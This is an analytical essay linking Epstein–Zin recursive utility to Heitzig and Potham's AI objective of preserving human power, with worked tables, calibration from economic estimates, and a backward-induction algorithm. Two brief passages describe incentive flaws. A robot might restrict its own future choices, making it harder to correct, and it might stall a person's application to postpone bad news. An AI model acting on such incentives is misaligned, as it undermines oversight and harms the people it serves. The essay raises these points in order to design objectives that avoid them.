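Economists ran into this problem with consumption. In their standard model, a person's consumption c in each period earns a score, later scores count for less, and the person ranks prospects by the expected total. The usual score is

c^(1 − R) / (1 − R),

where R is a positive number other than 1. The larger R is, the more sharply the curve bends. At R = 2 the score is minus one over c.

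Suppose consumption c is either 2 or 8 in each period, each period scores −1/c, and there is no discounting. Someone who alternates between 2 and 8 scores −½ and −⅛, an average of −0.3125 per period. The expected score per period is the same if a single coin toss decides between 2 forever and 8 forever, or if a new toss decides each period. All three prospects are worth as much as a steady 3.2. The model applies a concave function to each period's consumption before averaging, so it doesn't matter whether the 2s and 8s come from different periods or from different outcomes of a toss.

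R therefore determines both the person's aversion to risk and their elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ (psi), which equals 1/R and measures how readily someone gives up consumption in one period to have more in another. A low ψ means a strong dislike of unevenness. Tai (2026), in *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein–Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon*, points out that an investor in this model can't have unrelated attitudes to risky assets and to spreading consumption over time. O'Neil (2020), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utility Models in L_p*, recounts that standard theories of risk don't easily explain why shares have returned about 6 percent a year more than safe assets. A very high R would help explain the gap, but because it means a very low ψ, it would also imply that people strongly dislike any growth in their consumption.

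### The Epstein–Zin recursion

*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) partly separated aversion to fluctuation from aversion to risk. Its decision maker can care about when uncertainty resolves. Of two lotteries with the same payoffs and probabilities, the decision maker may prefer the one whose result comes out sooner. No single utility function applied to the list of payoffs can represent such choices.

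Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and separately Philippe Weil, turned this idea into a model with one parameter for unevenness and another for risk. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, valued a prospect by recursion, which means computing its value now from what happens now and from its value in the next period:

V (now) = [(1 − β) × c^(1 − 1/ψ) + β × M^(1 − 1/ψ)]^(1 / (1 − 1/ψ)),

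M = [expected value of V (next)^(1 − R)]^(1 / (1 − R)).

The parts do the following work.

- M is the certainty equivalent of the future, that is, the sure value that the person would accept in exchange for the uncertain V of the next period. Only R affects how M treats the gamble.
- The exponent 1 − 1/ψ bends present consumption and M before the formula adds them. Only ψ affects this step, and by now the future is a single sure number, so the step compares now with later and involves no chance.
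- β is a discount factor, and the weights 1 − β and β add up to 1.
- The outer exponent undoes the bending, so V comes out in units of consumption. Someone who consumes a steady 5 for ever has a V of 5. V is therefore a steady equivalent.

With ψ = ½ and R = 3, and with two periods of equal weight, the certain alternation between 2 and 8 is still worth a steady 3.2, but the single toss between 2 in both periods and 8 in both is now worth only 2.74. If R equals 1/ψ, the exponents cancel and the recursion reduces to the standard model. *Optimal Consumption-Investment with Epstein-Zin Utility under Leverage Constraint* (Tian, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also points out this special case.

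Separating the two aversions makes the model harder to solve. The value of a consumption path depends on its own future value through a nonlinear equation, and O'Neil describes how hard it is to prove that this equation has exactly one solution. The early proofs required bounded growth in consumption, which rules out most models of asset prices. This restriction should matter less to an AI designer, because power is bounded above and below when the number of possible goals is finite.

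### The same recursion in bits

A person with I bits of power has 2^I options. If options take the place of consumption, the recursion carries over once its exponents match the ones already in use. Heitzig and Potham's score for a period, with one person and ξ at 1, is −2^(−ηI), or minus the number of options raised to the power −η. So

1 − 1/ψ = −η, which gives ψ = 1 / (1 + η).

An η of 1 corresponds to a ψ of ½, and adding up bits with no penalty corresponds to a ψ of 1. A ψ above 1 would reward fluctuation in bits, which matters to anyone who borrows a value of ψ from finance. Risk works the same way. If 1 − R = −κ, then κ (kappa) is aversion to risk measured in bits, and with v for the value in bits the recursion becomes

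2^(−ηv) = (1 − γ_r) × 2^(−ηI) + γ_r × 2^(−ηm),

m = −(1/κ) × log₂ (expected value of 2^(−κv) in the next period).

When κ equals η, the two steps reduce to an ordinary discounted sum, and a single value sets both aversion to fluctuation and aversion to risk. When κ is near 0, the objective barely penalizes gambles in bits, whatever η is.

### How Heitzig and Potham arrive at ρ

Heitzig and Potham assume a value T for each possible future instead of starting from this recursion, and ask how to combine these values into one number L. They impose five conditions.

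- **L1:** L depends only on how probable each value of T is.
- **L2:** L changes continuously with those values and rises when they rise.
- **L3:** If two plans share a possible outcome with the same probability, what happens in that outcome doesn't affect which plan ranks higher. For instance, two plans may both carry a 10 percent chance of the same flood. Their ranking then can't depend on how bad the flood would be.
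- **L4 and L5:** Delay invariance and additivity hold for L, as T7 and T8 required for T.

The first three conditions are enough for the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, on which expected utility rests. L must rank plans by the expected value of some increasing function of T. L4 then leaves only straight lines and exponential functions, as T7 did for the score of a single period. L5 adds the logarithm, because the expected values of exponentials from two unrelated gambles multiply. Three formulas remain. One is the expected value of T, one rewards uncertainty about T, and one penalizes it:

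L = −log₂ (expected value of 2^(−ρT)), with ρ above 0.

Heitzig and Potham choose this one because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty, and give no further reason. Putting in their formula for T gives

L = −log₂ (expected value of (discounted sum of 2^(−ηP))^ρ).

For each possible future, the calculation adds up the shortfalls from unlimited power and raises the total to the exponent ρ. It then averages the results over the possible futures and takes the negative logarithm.

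In bits the calculation is easier to follow. With one person and ξ at 1, let S be the steady equivalent of each possible course, computed with η as before. The steady equivalent of the gamble is then

−(1/(ηρ)) × log₂ (expected value of 2^(−ηρS)).

The formula for fluctuation thus applies a second time, to the possible courses instead of the periods, with ηρ in place of η. So ηρ corresponds to κ, and ρ is the ratio of aversion to risk to aversion to fluctuation. This ratio is called theta in the literature on Epstein–Zin preferences. Tai, like Heitzig and Potham, requires it to be positive. Tai also reports that when it exceeds 1, in continuous time with no end date, a single stream of consumption can have several values that all satisfy the recursion. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by modelling a finite world in which every course ends.

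### Three prospects under three values of ρ

The table applies the formula to two periods, with η = 1 and no discounting. In every row, power is 1 bit and 3 bits equally often, so expected power is 2 bits.

| Prospect | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss decides between 1, 1 and 3, 3 | 1.83 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| A new toss in each period | 1.75 | 1.68 | 1.56 |
| Certain alternation of 1 and 3 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

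ρ = 1 is not neutral about risk. It penalizes Priya's toss exactly as much as Omar's alternation, 0.32 bits. Neutrality is the limit as ρ approaches 0, where the three prospects are worth 2, 1.84 and 1.68 bits and only the fluctuation costs anything. Below 1, Priya is better off than Omar, since whatever happens she will have a steady life. Above 1, Omar is better off, since he is sure to get his share of good periods and she might get none.

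The middle row always falls between the others because a fresh toss in each period mixes the two kinds of unevenness. For small swings, the cost in bits is about

(ln 2 / 2) × (η × variance within courses + ηρ × variance between courses).

The variance within courses measures how much power moves around its average over the course that actually occurs. The variance between courses measures how much that average differs from one possible course to another. All of Priya's variance is between courses. Omar has only one possible course, so all of his variance is within it. With a new toss in each of two periods, half the variance is within courses and half is between them. Over many periods, nearly all of it would be within courses, because good and bad luck even out.

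Mas and Pallais's job applicants wanted the same premium for irregular hours whether those hours were fixed or changing. This resembles the first two rows at ρ = 1, but the estimate was imprecise enough to be consistent with ρ above or below 1.

The penalty on Priya's gamble depends on the product ηρ, so lowering η alone weakens it. Suppose a designer decides that good days make up for bad ones and lowers η from 1 to 0.1 while leaving ρ at 1. That penalty then falls by about nine tenths, and the designer would have to raise ρ to 10 to restore it. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 100, Omar's alternation scores 2.00 bits and Priya's toss scores 1.68, the reverse of what happens when ρ is near 0.

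### Risks that everyone shares

The table describes one person. With people-first aggregation, ρ acts on uncertainty about P, the aggregate power of everyone, and individual luck mostly cancels out in P. Suppose 1,000 people will each have either 1 bit or 3 bits forever. In one case a separate coin toss decides each person's level, and in the other a single toss decides everyone's. With ξ = η = 1, the steady equivalents are as follows.

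| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate toss for each person | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| One toss for everyone | 1.83 | 1.68 | 1.46 |

Each person faces the same gamble in both worlds. With separate tosses, the population is sure to end up unequal, and ξ sets the penalty for that inequality. With one toss, everyone ends up equal but possibly weak, and ρ sets the penalty for that risk. At ρ = 0.5, the robot prefers that everyone's power depend on the same toss.

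That preference is strange for an objective meant to prevent human disempowerment, since nobody can help anyone else when everyone is weak at once. The preference in this comparison switches at ηρ = 1, so a designer who wants the robot to prefer separate tosses needs a ρ above 1/η. Lowering η to 0.1 and leaving ρ at 1 therefore softens the penalty on ordinary ups and downs but also makes the robot favour concentrated risk.

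### Whole courses or one step at a time

Heitzig and Potham's formula and the Epstein–Zin recursion agree when a single coin toss at the start resolves all uncertainty, but differ when uncertainty resolves gradually. The recursion takes a certainty equivalent at every step, while Heitzig and Potham evaluate each complete course of events and then apply ρ to the results. Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman took the second approach in the 1970s, when they measured aversion to risk by a curve applied to a person's utility from a whole bundle of goods.

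With a new toss for each period, η = 1 and ηρ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives 1.56 bits whether the second toss happens at the start or later. The Epstein–Zin recursion with κ = 2 also gives 1.56 bits if both tosses happen before the first period, but it gives 1.51 bits if the second toss does not happen until the second period.

Evaluating whole courses has a drawback, which the condition for a Bellman equation brings out. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the present period and the expected value of the next state, and most methods for computing an AI system's best action depend on one. At ρ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's L satisfies

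−2^(−L(now)) = −2^(−ηP(now)) + γ_r × expected value of −2^(−L(next)).

This works at ρ = 1 because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the present period's shortfall separates from the rest. At any other ρ, the present shortfall is inside a power with all the later ones and doesn't separate. But at ρ = 1 aversion to risk equals aversion to fluctuation, so the two attitudes again can't vary independently.

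Giving up ρ = 1 complicates the computation, and it also means that the plan the robot prefers today may not be the one it prefers tomorrow. Suppose η is 1, ρ is 2, and Nadia has 1 bit in the first of two periods. For the second period, the robot can either give her a certain 1.5 bits or toss a coin for 1 or 3. Judged from the first period, the toss is as good as a certain 1.58 bits, so the robot prefers it. Judged from the second period, the toss is as good as only 1.46 bits, so the robot prefers the certain 1.5. The preference reverses only because Nadia's first period has passed and dropped out of the sum.

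Heitzig and Potham's robot predicts its own future conduct when it computes L, so it would foresee the switch and might act beforehand to prevent it. An objective that gives a system reasons to restrict its own later choices makes the system harder to predict and correct, even if the stakes in this example are small. As with turn-taking, the remedy is to carry the accumulated shortfall forward.

*Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2019) observes that no existing model of preferences over time has all three of the properties in its title, which a designer might want here. Each of the formulas for power also lacks at least one of them.

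| Objective | Keeps to its plan | Indifferent to when uncertainty resolves | Separate attitudes to risk and fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heitzig and Potham, ρ = 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Epstein–Zin recursion, κ different from η | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heitzig and Potham, ρ other than 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

Kubler and colleagues find conditions under which one model has all three properties, but only for the problem of dividing money between consumption and investments. A designer of an AI objective still has to decide which property to give up, and the main objections to separating the two attitudes help with that decision.

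### Paying to know sooner

An Epstein–Zin decision maker with κ above η prefers uncertainty to resolve early, even if nobody can act on the news. In the example above, resolving the second toss early was worth 0.05 bits. With κ at 0.5, below η, the preference reverses, and the two tosses are worth 1.75 bits if both happen at the outset and 1.79 if the second happens later.

Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, complain that researchers who used recursive utility to explain asset prices examined aversion to fluctuation and aversion to risk carefully, but ignored how much an investor with their chosen parameters would pay to resolve uncertainty early. In the 2012 version of a well-known model of stock returns by Ravi Bansal and colleagues, the investor would pay 85 percent of her wealth to resolve all uncertainty about her future consumption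 early, although she could not act on what she learned.

This objection still applies when the good is power. Early knowledge does help people plan, but Heitzig and Potham's measure already includes that benefit. In the example of the two workshops, being told each morning which one was open raised Nadia's power by 0.28 bits. Adding a preference for early resolution would count that benefit twice, and would also reward early resolution where it brings no benefit.

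The recursion would also reward the wrong event, the resolution of uncertainty rather than Nadia's learning of it. Economists usually assume that the investor learns the news when uncertainty resolves. In a model of the world like Heitzig and Potham's, uncertainty resolves when the world reaches a new state, whether or not anyone tells Nadia. A robot with κ above η would therefore have a reason to settle matters early, even in secret. Telling her would matter only if it changed what she could then attain.

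Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't include such a preference, because L1 makes L depend only on the probabilities of different values of T. Their measure of power still depends on when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose four of Nadia's goals depend on a permit that an office will grant with probability ½, and a fifth goal is already satisfied. Without discounting, each of the four goals has a capability C of ½ while the decision is pending. With ζ = 2, she then has 1 + 4 × ¼ = 2 options, or 1 bit. If the office grants the permit, she has 5 options, or 2.32 bits. If it refuses, she has 1 option, or 0 bits.

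| Decision, over two periods with η = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| After the first period | 0.91 | 0.86 |

At ρ = 1 the objective scores higher if the office keeps her waiting, because a period at 1 bit while she waits scores better than an even chance of 2.32 bits or none. A robot that handled the application would therefore have a reason to stall. The incentive disappears if the permit is useless after the first period, since a late decision then leaves her with 0 bits throughout. It remains for any decision that people can wait for without losing an option, and η and ρ can't remove it, because they only act on power levels that C has already produced. Someone testing such an objective should check whether the system postpones bad news.

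### A plan that is worse however chance turns out

Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017) raise a different objection in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*. Preferences are monotone if they never reject a plan that turns out better than the alternative whatever happens. Several of the recursive models proposed by Epstein and Zin and by Weil violate this seemingly minimal requirement.

The same failure occurs with power. In the table below, Nadia has some number of options today, and a coin toss after today decides how many she has tomorrow. The steady equivalents are also in options and use η = 1 with no discounting. The last two columns give each plan's value before the toss, with κ = 2 in the Epstein–Zin recursion and ρ = 2 in Heitzig and Potham's formula.

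| Plan | Today | Tomorrow, heads or tails | Steady equivalent, heads or tails | Epstein–Zin | Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 or 6 | 3.43 or 4.80 | 3.89 | 3.95 |
| B | 3 | 4 or 12 | 3.43 or 4.80 | 3.85 | 3.95 |
| B with a little more today | 3.03 | 4 or 12 | 3.45 or 4.84 | 3.87 | 3.97 |

Plans A and B are equally good whichever way the coin lands, but the recursion ranks A above B because it evaluates tomorrow's gamble in isolation, and tomorrow's options vary proportionally more under B. The third plan is better than A in both cases, yet the recursion ranks it below A. Heitzig and Potham's formula ranks it first, as L1 and L2 guarantee.

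The differences in the table are small, but the objection applies to power as much as to consumption, and perhaps more strongly. An investor with odd preferences mainly affects her own money, whereas a robot with these preferences would choose a plan that leaves Nadia worse off by the robot's own standards whichever way the coin lands, and it could not justify that to her afterwards.

There is a way to keep the recursion and avoid the failure. Bommier and colleagues show that the monotone recursive preferences include a class called risk-sensitive preferences. These add the present period's score to the discounted certainty equivalent of the future, and compute that certainty equivalent with an exponential function. In bits, the simplest version is

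v = I + γ_r × m,

with m as in the recursion above. This version penalizes risk and doesn't penalize certain fluctuation at all. To penalize both, a designer can use −2^(−ηI) as the score and keep the exponential for risk. The resulting objective keeps to its plans, and it never prefers something that is worse however chance turns out. It does break delay invariance, since an exponential curve around scores that are themselves exponential can reverse a ranking when everyone's power falls by the same number of bits. The case for that condition was already weak. With a γ_r below 1, this objective also still favours early resolution.

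Monotone preferences have a practical advantage for anyone setting a risk parameter. Bommier and Le Grand (2019), in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, prove that with monotone recursive preferences, more risk aversion always means more saving when income is uncertain. The counterpart for power would be a robot that holds back some of its resources for emergencies. A designer who raises the risk parameter expects a more cautious system, and raising ρ in Heitzig and Potham's formula should have that effect, because it puts more weight on the outcomes with the least power, where a reserve helps most.

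### Pairing the larger gain with the earlier date

David Dillenberger, Daniel Gottlieb and Pietro Ortoleva base their objection on a principle they call stochastic impatience. Suppose a coin flip decides whether someone receives a large or a small prize, and one prize must arrive later than the other. An impatient person would presumably want the large prize to be the earlier one. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva show that, across a broad class of models, people have this preference only if their aversion to risk is not too high relative to the inverse of ψ. The values that finance researchers commonly use in Epstein–Zin models violate this condition.

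Heitzig and Potham's ρ can violate it too. Suppose Nadia has 1 bit of power and γ_r is 0.9. A coin toss decides whether her power rises permanently to 5 bits or to 2 bits. Before the toss, the robot must choose which rise would start at once if it occurred. The other would start one period later.

| Which rise would start at once | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The rise to 5 bits | 2.71 | 2.35 |
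| The rise to 2 bits | 2.61 | 2.43 |

The robot schedules the larger rise for the earlier date at ρ = 1, but the smaller one at ρ = 2. The choice changes because Nadia's total shortfall is much greater if she gets only 2 bits, and a higher ρ gives more weight to that case.

This objection is the weakest of the three when the good is power. Stochastic impatience sounds right for prizes added to a comfortable life. But a designer who raises ρ above 1 wants the robot to prioritize the outcome in which a person ends up with little, and that means bringing help forward in that outcome. The violation also requires large gains. Roughly, stochastic impatience holds as long as ρ times the share of the remaining shortfall that a gain removes is below 1. Here the two gains remove 94 and 50 percent of the shortfall. A single good day in a long life removes almost none of it, so the robot would still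 put the better day first even with a fairly high ρ.

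## Setting the strength of the penalty

Every formula for the penalty contains a number that a designer has to choose. Nobody seems to have measured how much people dislike fluctuation in their power, so the designer cannot look this number up. Heitzig and Potham call theirs, η, a normative parameter. They note that larger values make power smoother over time, and they leave the effects of particular values to future research. In their gridworld experiment they set η to 1.1, choosing it and the other settings to reflect their theoretical requirements and standard practice in reinforcement learning.

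The best-studied substitute is consumption. Economists have published thousands of estimates of ψ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and for one person with ξ at 1, each converts to η = 1/ψ − 1. An elasticity of 0.5 gives an η of 1. The gridworld's η of 1.1 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.48, close to a value that many economists treat as standard. This is probably a coincidence, since Heitzig and Potham required η to exceed 1 for other reasons.

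### What the consumption estimates imply

Most estimates come from how people respond to interest rates. When rates rise, saving pays better, and people who don't mind uneven consumption will spend less now and more later. Economists therefore measure how much faster consumption grows when the real rate of return is higher. With an elasticity of 0.5, a rise of one percentage point in the rate increases consumption growth by about half a point.

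Havranek (2013), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 169 published studies. They average 0.5, but he argues that this is entirely due to publication bias. If the true elasticity is small, noisy studies should sometimes produce negative estimates, which make no theoretical sense, and sometimes large positive ones. Researchers tend to drop the negative estimates and publish the others. One sign of this is that estimates rise by about two for each unit of their standard error, as if researchers kept trying specifications until their result was statistically significant.

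After correcting for the bias, Havranek gets an average of zero from data on whole economies and about 0.2 from data on households. For households that own assets, he gets 0.3 to 0.4, the range he recommends using. He sees little support for any value above 0.8.

Newer work doesn't all agree. *Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution in the Euro Area* (Marencak and Nghiem, 2024) uses a European survey of consumers' expectations to estimate the elasticity at 0.7 to 0.8, higher than estimates for the United States. This is one study, and its estimate is at the top of the range Havranek considers plausible.

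The table converts these values and some that economists use in their models. Its last column gives the steady equivalent for Omar, whose power alternates between 1 and 3 bits.

| Source of the value | Elasticity | η | Omar's steady equivalent in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value in the models Havranek lists | 2 | −0.5 | 2.17 |
| Bansal and Yaron's model of stock returns | 1.5 | −0.33 | 2.11 |
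| Marencak and Nghiem, euro area | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 1.85 to 1.91 |
| Average of published estimates | 0.5 | 1 | 1.68 |
| Heitzig and Potham's gridworld | 0.48 | 1.1 | 1.65 |
| Households with assets, corrected | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 1.40 to 1.55 |
| All households, corrected | 0.2 | 4 | 1.25 |

The first two rows can't be used for a penalty because their η is negative. The corrected figure for whole economies can't be used either, because an elasticity of zero makes η infinite, so only the worst period would count. Between these extremes, the choice of η matters less than one might expect from the spread of values. For η between 0.25 and 2.3, the value affects the robot's choice between Omar's course and a steady one only if the steady one offers between 1.40 and 1.91 bits.

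The conversion also magnifies errors at low elasticities. Lowering the elasticity from 0.8 to 0.7 raises η by 0.18, but lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 raises η by 0.83. Even the middle of the range is poorly known. For models of the Czech economy, *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (2014) supports a starting assumption of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a spread wide enough to easily include elasticities above 1.

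It also isn't clear which parameter the estimate should set. For one person with ξ other than 1, the formula's curvature in power depends on ξ × η, so the converted value has to be divided by ξ to get η. With people-first aggregation in a large population, household estimates would mostly inform ξ, which the designer also needs for protecting the least powerful. Data on whole economies come closer to the shared fluctuations that η controls, and those data give an elasticity of zero.

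### Risk aversion

Choosing a value for ρ requires estimates of risk aversion that don't assume it equals 1/ψ. Almost all of Havranek's studies do assume this, and economists disagree about what their estimates mean. Robert Hall took them to measure substitution over time, while Narayana Kocherlakota argued that they are more informative about risk aversion.

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, therefore used only studies that separate the two attitudes, mostly with Epstein–Zin preferences. They collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After they corrected for publication bias, which had inflated the average about sevenfold, the mean R was 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. Modellers most often use 10.

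Since κ is R − 1, the economics figure implies no aversion to gambles in bits, and the finance figures imply a κ between 1 and 6. Elminejad and colleagues' best guess for the elasticity is one third, which makes η equal to 2. Since ρ is κ divided by η, it could be anywhere from 0 to 3. At the low end, the robot would apply no penalty to a single coin toss over Priya's whole future while penalizing Omar's schedule by 0.54 bits, even though he knows it in advance. Few designers would deliberately choose that combination, though it follows from the averages.

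### Measuring both attitudes in the same people

Estimates for the two attitudes usually come from different people and different methods, so their ratio is unreliable. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying the same people about each attitude. They found only weak correlations, which is a reason not to infer the elasticity from attitudes to risk or inequality.

In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, Andersen, Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2016) went further by measuring how attitudes to risk and delay combine. They gave a representative sample of Danish adults three kinds of task, including lotteries paid the same day, which show how people feel about risk, and choices between a smaller amount sooner and a larger one later, which show how much people discount later payments.

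In the new task, participants chose between two lotteries that each paid out on two dates, between two weeks and a year apart. Lottery A always gave one large and one small payment, and chance decided which came first. Lottery B gave either two large payments or two small ones. When each outcome has a probability of one half, both lotteries offer the same chance of a large payment on each date. Someone who values a lottery by adding up the expected utility from each date is then indifferent between them, however strongly they discount and however averse they are to risk on a single date. Someone who prefers A dislikes positive correlation between the two payments, which economists call correlation aversion.

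The Danes were correlation averse on average, and this contributed significantly to the premium they would pay to avoid risk spread over time. Correlation aversion corresponds to ρ above 1 in Heitzig and Potham's formula, which ranks A above B in that case and ranks them equally at ρ = 1. If attitudes to money were a guide to attitudes to power, ρ should therefore exceed 1.

Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, tested this without assuming any particular formula. Because people might exaggerate the difference between such lotteries when comparing them side by side, they asked participants to value each one separately, as a sure amount paid immediately. For example, a lottery might pay €10 or €5 on each of two dates, with payments that always match, always differ, or are drawn independently. On average, people valued the lottery with differing payments most and the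 one with matching payments least.

Participants' preferences varied a lot around these averages. Between 21 and 31 percent preferred correlation, and 29 to 46 percent didn't care about it. Most also didn't treat positive and negative correlation as opposites. Some, for instance, disliked matching payments without liking opposite ones. No value of ρ can reproduce that pattern, because any objective that ranks prospects by the expected value of some function of the whole course must favor negative correlation if it disfavors positive correlation.

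Rohde and Yu also varied when participants would learn the outcome, and found no effect on how they valued the lotteries. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) had called the size of any premium for early news an empirical question. This null result counts against building such a premium into an objective through an Epstein–Zin recursion with κ above η.

### Why climate economists separate the two

Climate policy gives economists a practical reason to set the parameters independently. Suppose people consume four times as much in a century as they do today. In the standard model with R at 2, an extra unit of consumption for them counts one sixteenth as much as a unit today. If an economist who fears a climate catastrophe raises R to 10, that weight falls to about one millionth. The model then puts almost no weight on future damage because the economist fears risk more, unless the catastrophe leaves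 people poorer than they are now.

With Epstein–Zin preferences, the economist can keep 1/ψ at 2 for comparing generations and use 10 only for uncertain outcomes. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions*, name several climate models that do this, including one in which the planner learns about the climate while facing the risk of a tipping point. According to Stanca's *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023), aversion to risks that persist over time mainly drives the results in many such applications, including climate policy.

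An AI designer would face the same problem wherever people's power is growing. If one parameter set both attitudes, raising it to guard against a collapse would also make the robot care less about power that people gain later. Using separate parameters avoids this side effect, but climate economists still have to choose an elasticity from the same disputed literature.

### Asking people what steadiness is worth

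Instead of relying on consumption, a designer could ask people how much power they would give up to avoid fluctuations in it, and infer η from their answers. The economist Robert Lucas did the reverse for consumption in 1987. He assumed a degree of aversion to fluctuation and calculated that people would give up only a tiny fraction of one percent of their consumption to be rid of business cycles.

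Suppose a researcher tells Omar that for the next several years he can choose freely among 2 activities in one month and 8 in the next, on a fixed schedule. What constant number of activities would be just as good? Suppose he answers 3.5. That is 1.81 bits, so he would give up 0.19 of his average of 2 bits for steadiness. To find η, the researcher looks for the value at which

−(1/η) × log₂ (½ × 2^(−η) + ½ × 2^(−3η)) = 1.81.

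An η of 0.5 gives 1.83 and an η of 0.6 gives 1.80, so η is about 0.57, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.64. The shortcut for small swings, dividing the cost by 0.35 times the variance, gives 0.56. If Omar had said 4, η would be 0, and if he had said 3, it would be about 1.4. Because half an option changes η this much, the researcher would need many respondents or many questions.

The researcher could check the formula with further questions. If Omar alternates between 16 activities and 64, the same η predicts an answer of 28, because the formula doesn't depend on the starting level. An answer of 31 would suggest that he minds fluctuation mostly when he has little power, which would favour a penalty on shortfalls below a floor. The researcher could find ρ by asking about a single coin toss that gives him either 2 activities every month or 8 every month. An answer of 2.75 would imply that κ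 is about 2 and ρ is therefore about 3.5.

η may matter for power even though Lucas's figure is tiny. The loss from fluctuation grows with its variance, and national consumption stays within a few percent of its trend, while Omar's options vary by a factor of four.

Survey answers depend on the goals people expect to have, as does the pay that Mas and Pallais's applicants would forgo. Someone who has always wanted the same two activities would readily accept a steady 2, so the researcher would infer a very large η even if that person doesn't mind fluctuation at all. The question works better if Omar has to answer before he knows which activities he will want.

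### What changes between consumption and power

The estimates from interest rates describe people who can save and borrow. Havranek reports Annette Vissing-Jorgensen's argument that the underlying equation need not hold for households that own no assets, which is one reason he prefers the figure for asset holders. Power is much harder to store than wealth. A person can't save Monday's free choice for Thursday, although they can keep some of what it produces, such as money or skill. The method therefore applies least to the people whose position is most like Omar's.

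Saving also complicates the laboratory results. If a participant in Rohde and Yu's experiment puts both payments towards one weekend trip, opposite payments always total €15, while matching ones have an even chance of totaling €10 or €20. Preferring the certain €15 is then ordinary risk aversion, unrelated to time. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume participants can't move money freely between dates. An experiment on power could avoid the problem by giving people something they cannot store, such as control over a shared schedule in alternate weeks.

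The conversion from ψ to η may also use the wrong scale, because it treats the number of options as if it were consumption, so that doubling someone's income doubles their options. Heitzig and Potham, discussing how a robot would divide resources, think it plausible that *bits* rise in proportion to money if people can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. Doubling someone's money would then square their number of options. Under that relation, an elasticity of 0.5 gives η = 2/(0.69 × bits), which is about 1.4 for a person with 2 bits and 0.29 for a person with 10.

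Attitudes to time can also differ between goods. *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis of experiments, reports that people are less patient about health than about money and that their discount rates in the two domains appear to be independent. This concerns discounting, so it doesn't show that dislike of unevenness also varies between goods. But it weakens any assumption that an estimate made with money will hold for health, freedom of movement or a say at work.

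### Whose preferences should set the number

Even if a good survey existed, its respondents would disagree, and a single η would suit few of them. Marencak and Nghiem found lower elasticities in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands than in France, Spain and Italy. Taken literally, this means that a robot in Germany should smooth people's power more than one in Italy. Elasticities also vary over time in their data, so an η fixed when the system is built could go out of date.

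Time-first aggregation evaluates each life separately, so it can use each person's own η. But the formula in Heitzig and Potham's appendix would need adjusting. If two people each have a steady 1 bit of power, the one with an η of 2 adds a shortfall of ¼ per period and the one with an η of 1 adds ½. The person who dislikes fluctuation more would count as better off and get less priority, though they have the same power. Converting each person's course of power into its steady equivalent before combining people removes this distortion, but it doesn't stop people from overstating their η to get smoother treatment at others' expense.

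With people-first aggregation, η concerns how the whole population's power changes over time, and no individual can report a personal preference about that. Setting it is closer to a political judgment, such as whether a town should accept a month of severe restrictions in return for a better year. The people affected could make that judgment through whatever body already decides such things for them, with the choices described in terms of options gained and lost. Children and people not yet born can't take part, though they would live with the result longest.

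Inferring η from behaviour brings back part of the difficulty that led Heitzig and Potham to avoid inferring people's goals, as the dispute between Hall and Kocherlakota illustrates. A modest value announced as a policy choice, along with the resulting loss in bits, is easier to defend than 1.1 or any other number presented as revealed by people's choices.

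## Computing the penalty and training an agent on it

After choosing η, ξ and the discount factors, a designer still has to get an agent to act on them. This is easiest when ρ is 1 and a Bellman equation applies.

### The calculation when ρ is 1

The designer supplies the world model, the lists of possible goals and the model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham assume a finite world that never returns to an earlier state, so the calculation can use backward induction, which starts at the end states and works backwards. The steps for each state are as follows.

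1. **Robot's actions.** For each action, compute the expected value W of the next state. W is always negative. The robot takes the action with a probability proportional to (−expected W)^(−β_r), where β_r (beta) sets how strongly it favours the best action.
2. **Goal attainment.** Compute C for each person and goal from the values of C in the next states, using the robot's action probabilities from step 1.
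3. **Individual power.** Each person has I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ) bits.
4. **Aggregate power.** P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI)).
5. **Reward.** The period's reward is −2^(−ηP).
6. **Value.** W = reward + γ_r × expected W of the next state. In an end state, W is just the reward.

The penalty on fluctuation enters only at step 5, and it costs nothing extra to compute. Step 2 takes most of the work, because it repeats for every goal of every person. Heitzig and Potham suggest a shortcut in which every state of the world counts as one possible goal. If the world branches like a tree and people head for their goals one step at a time, the number of options then has a recursion of its own:

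options (now) = 1 + γ_h^ζ × sum over next states of (probability of getting there when trying to)^ζ × options (next).

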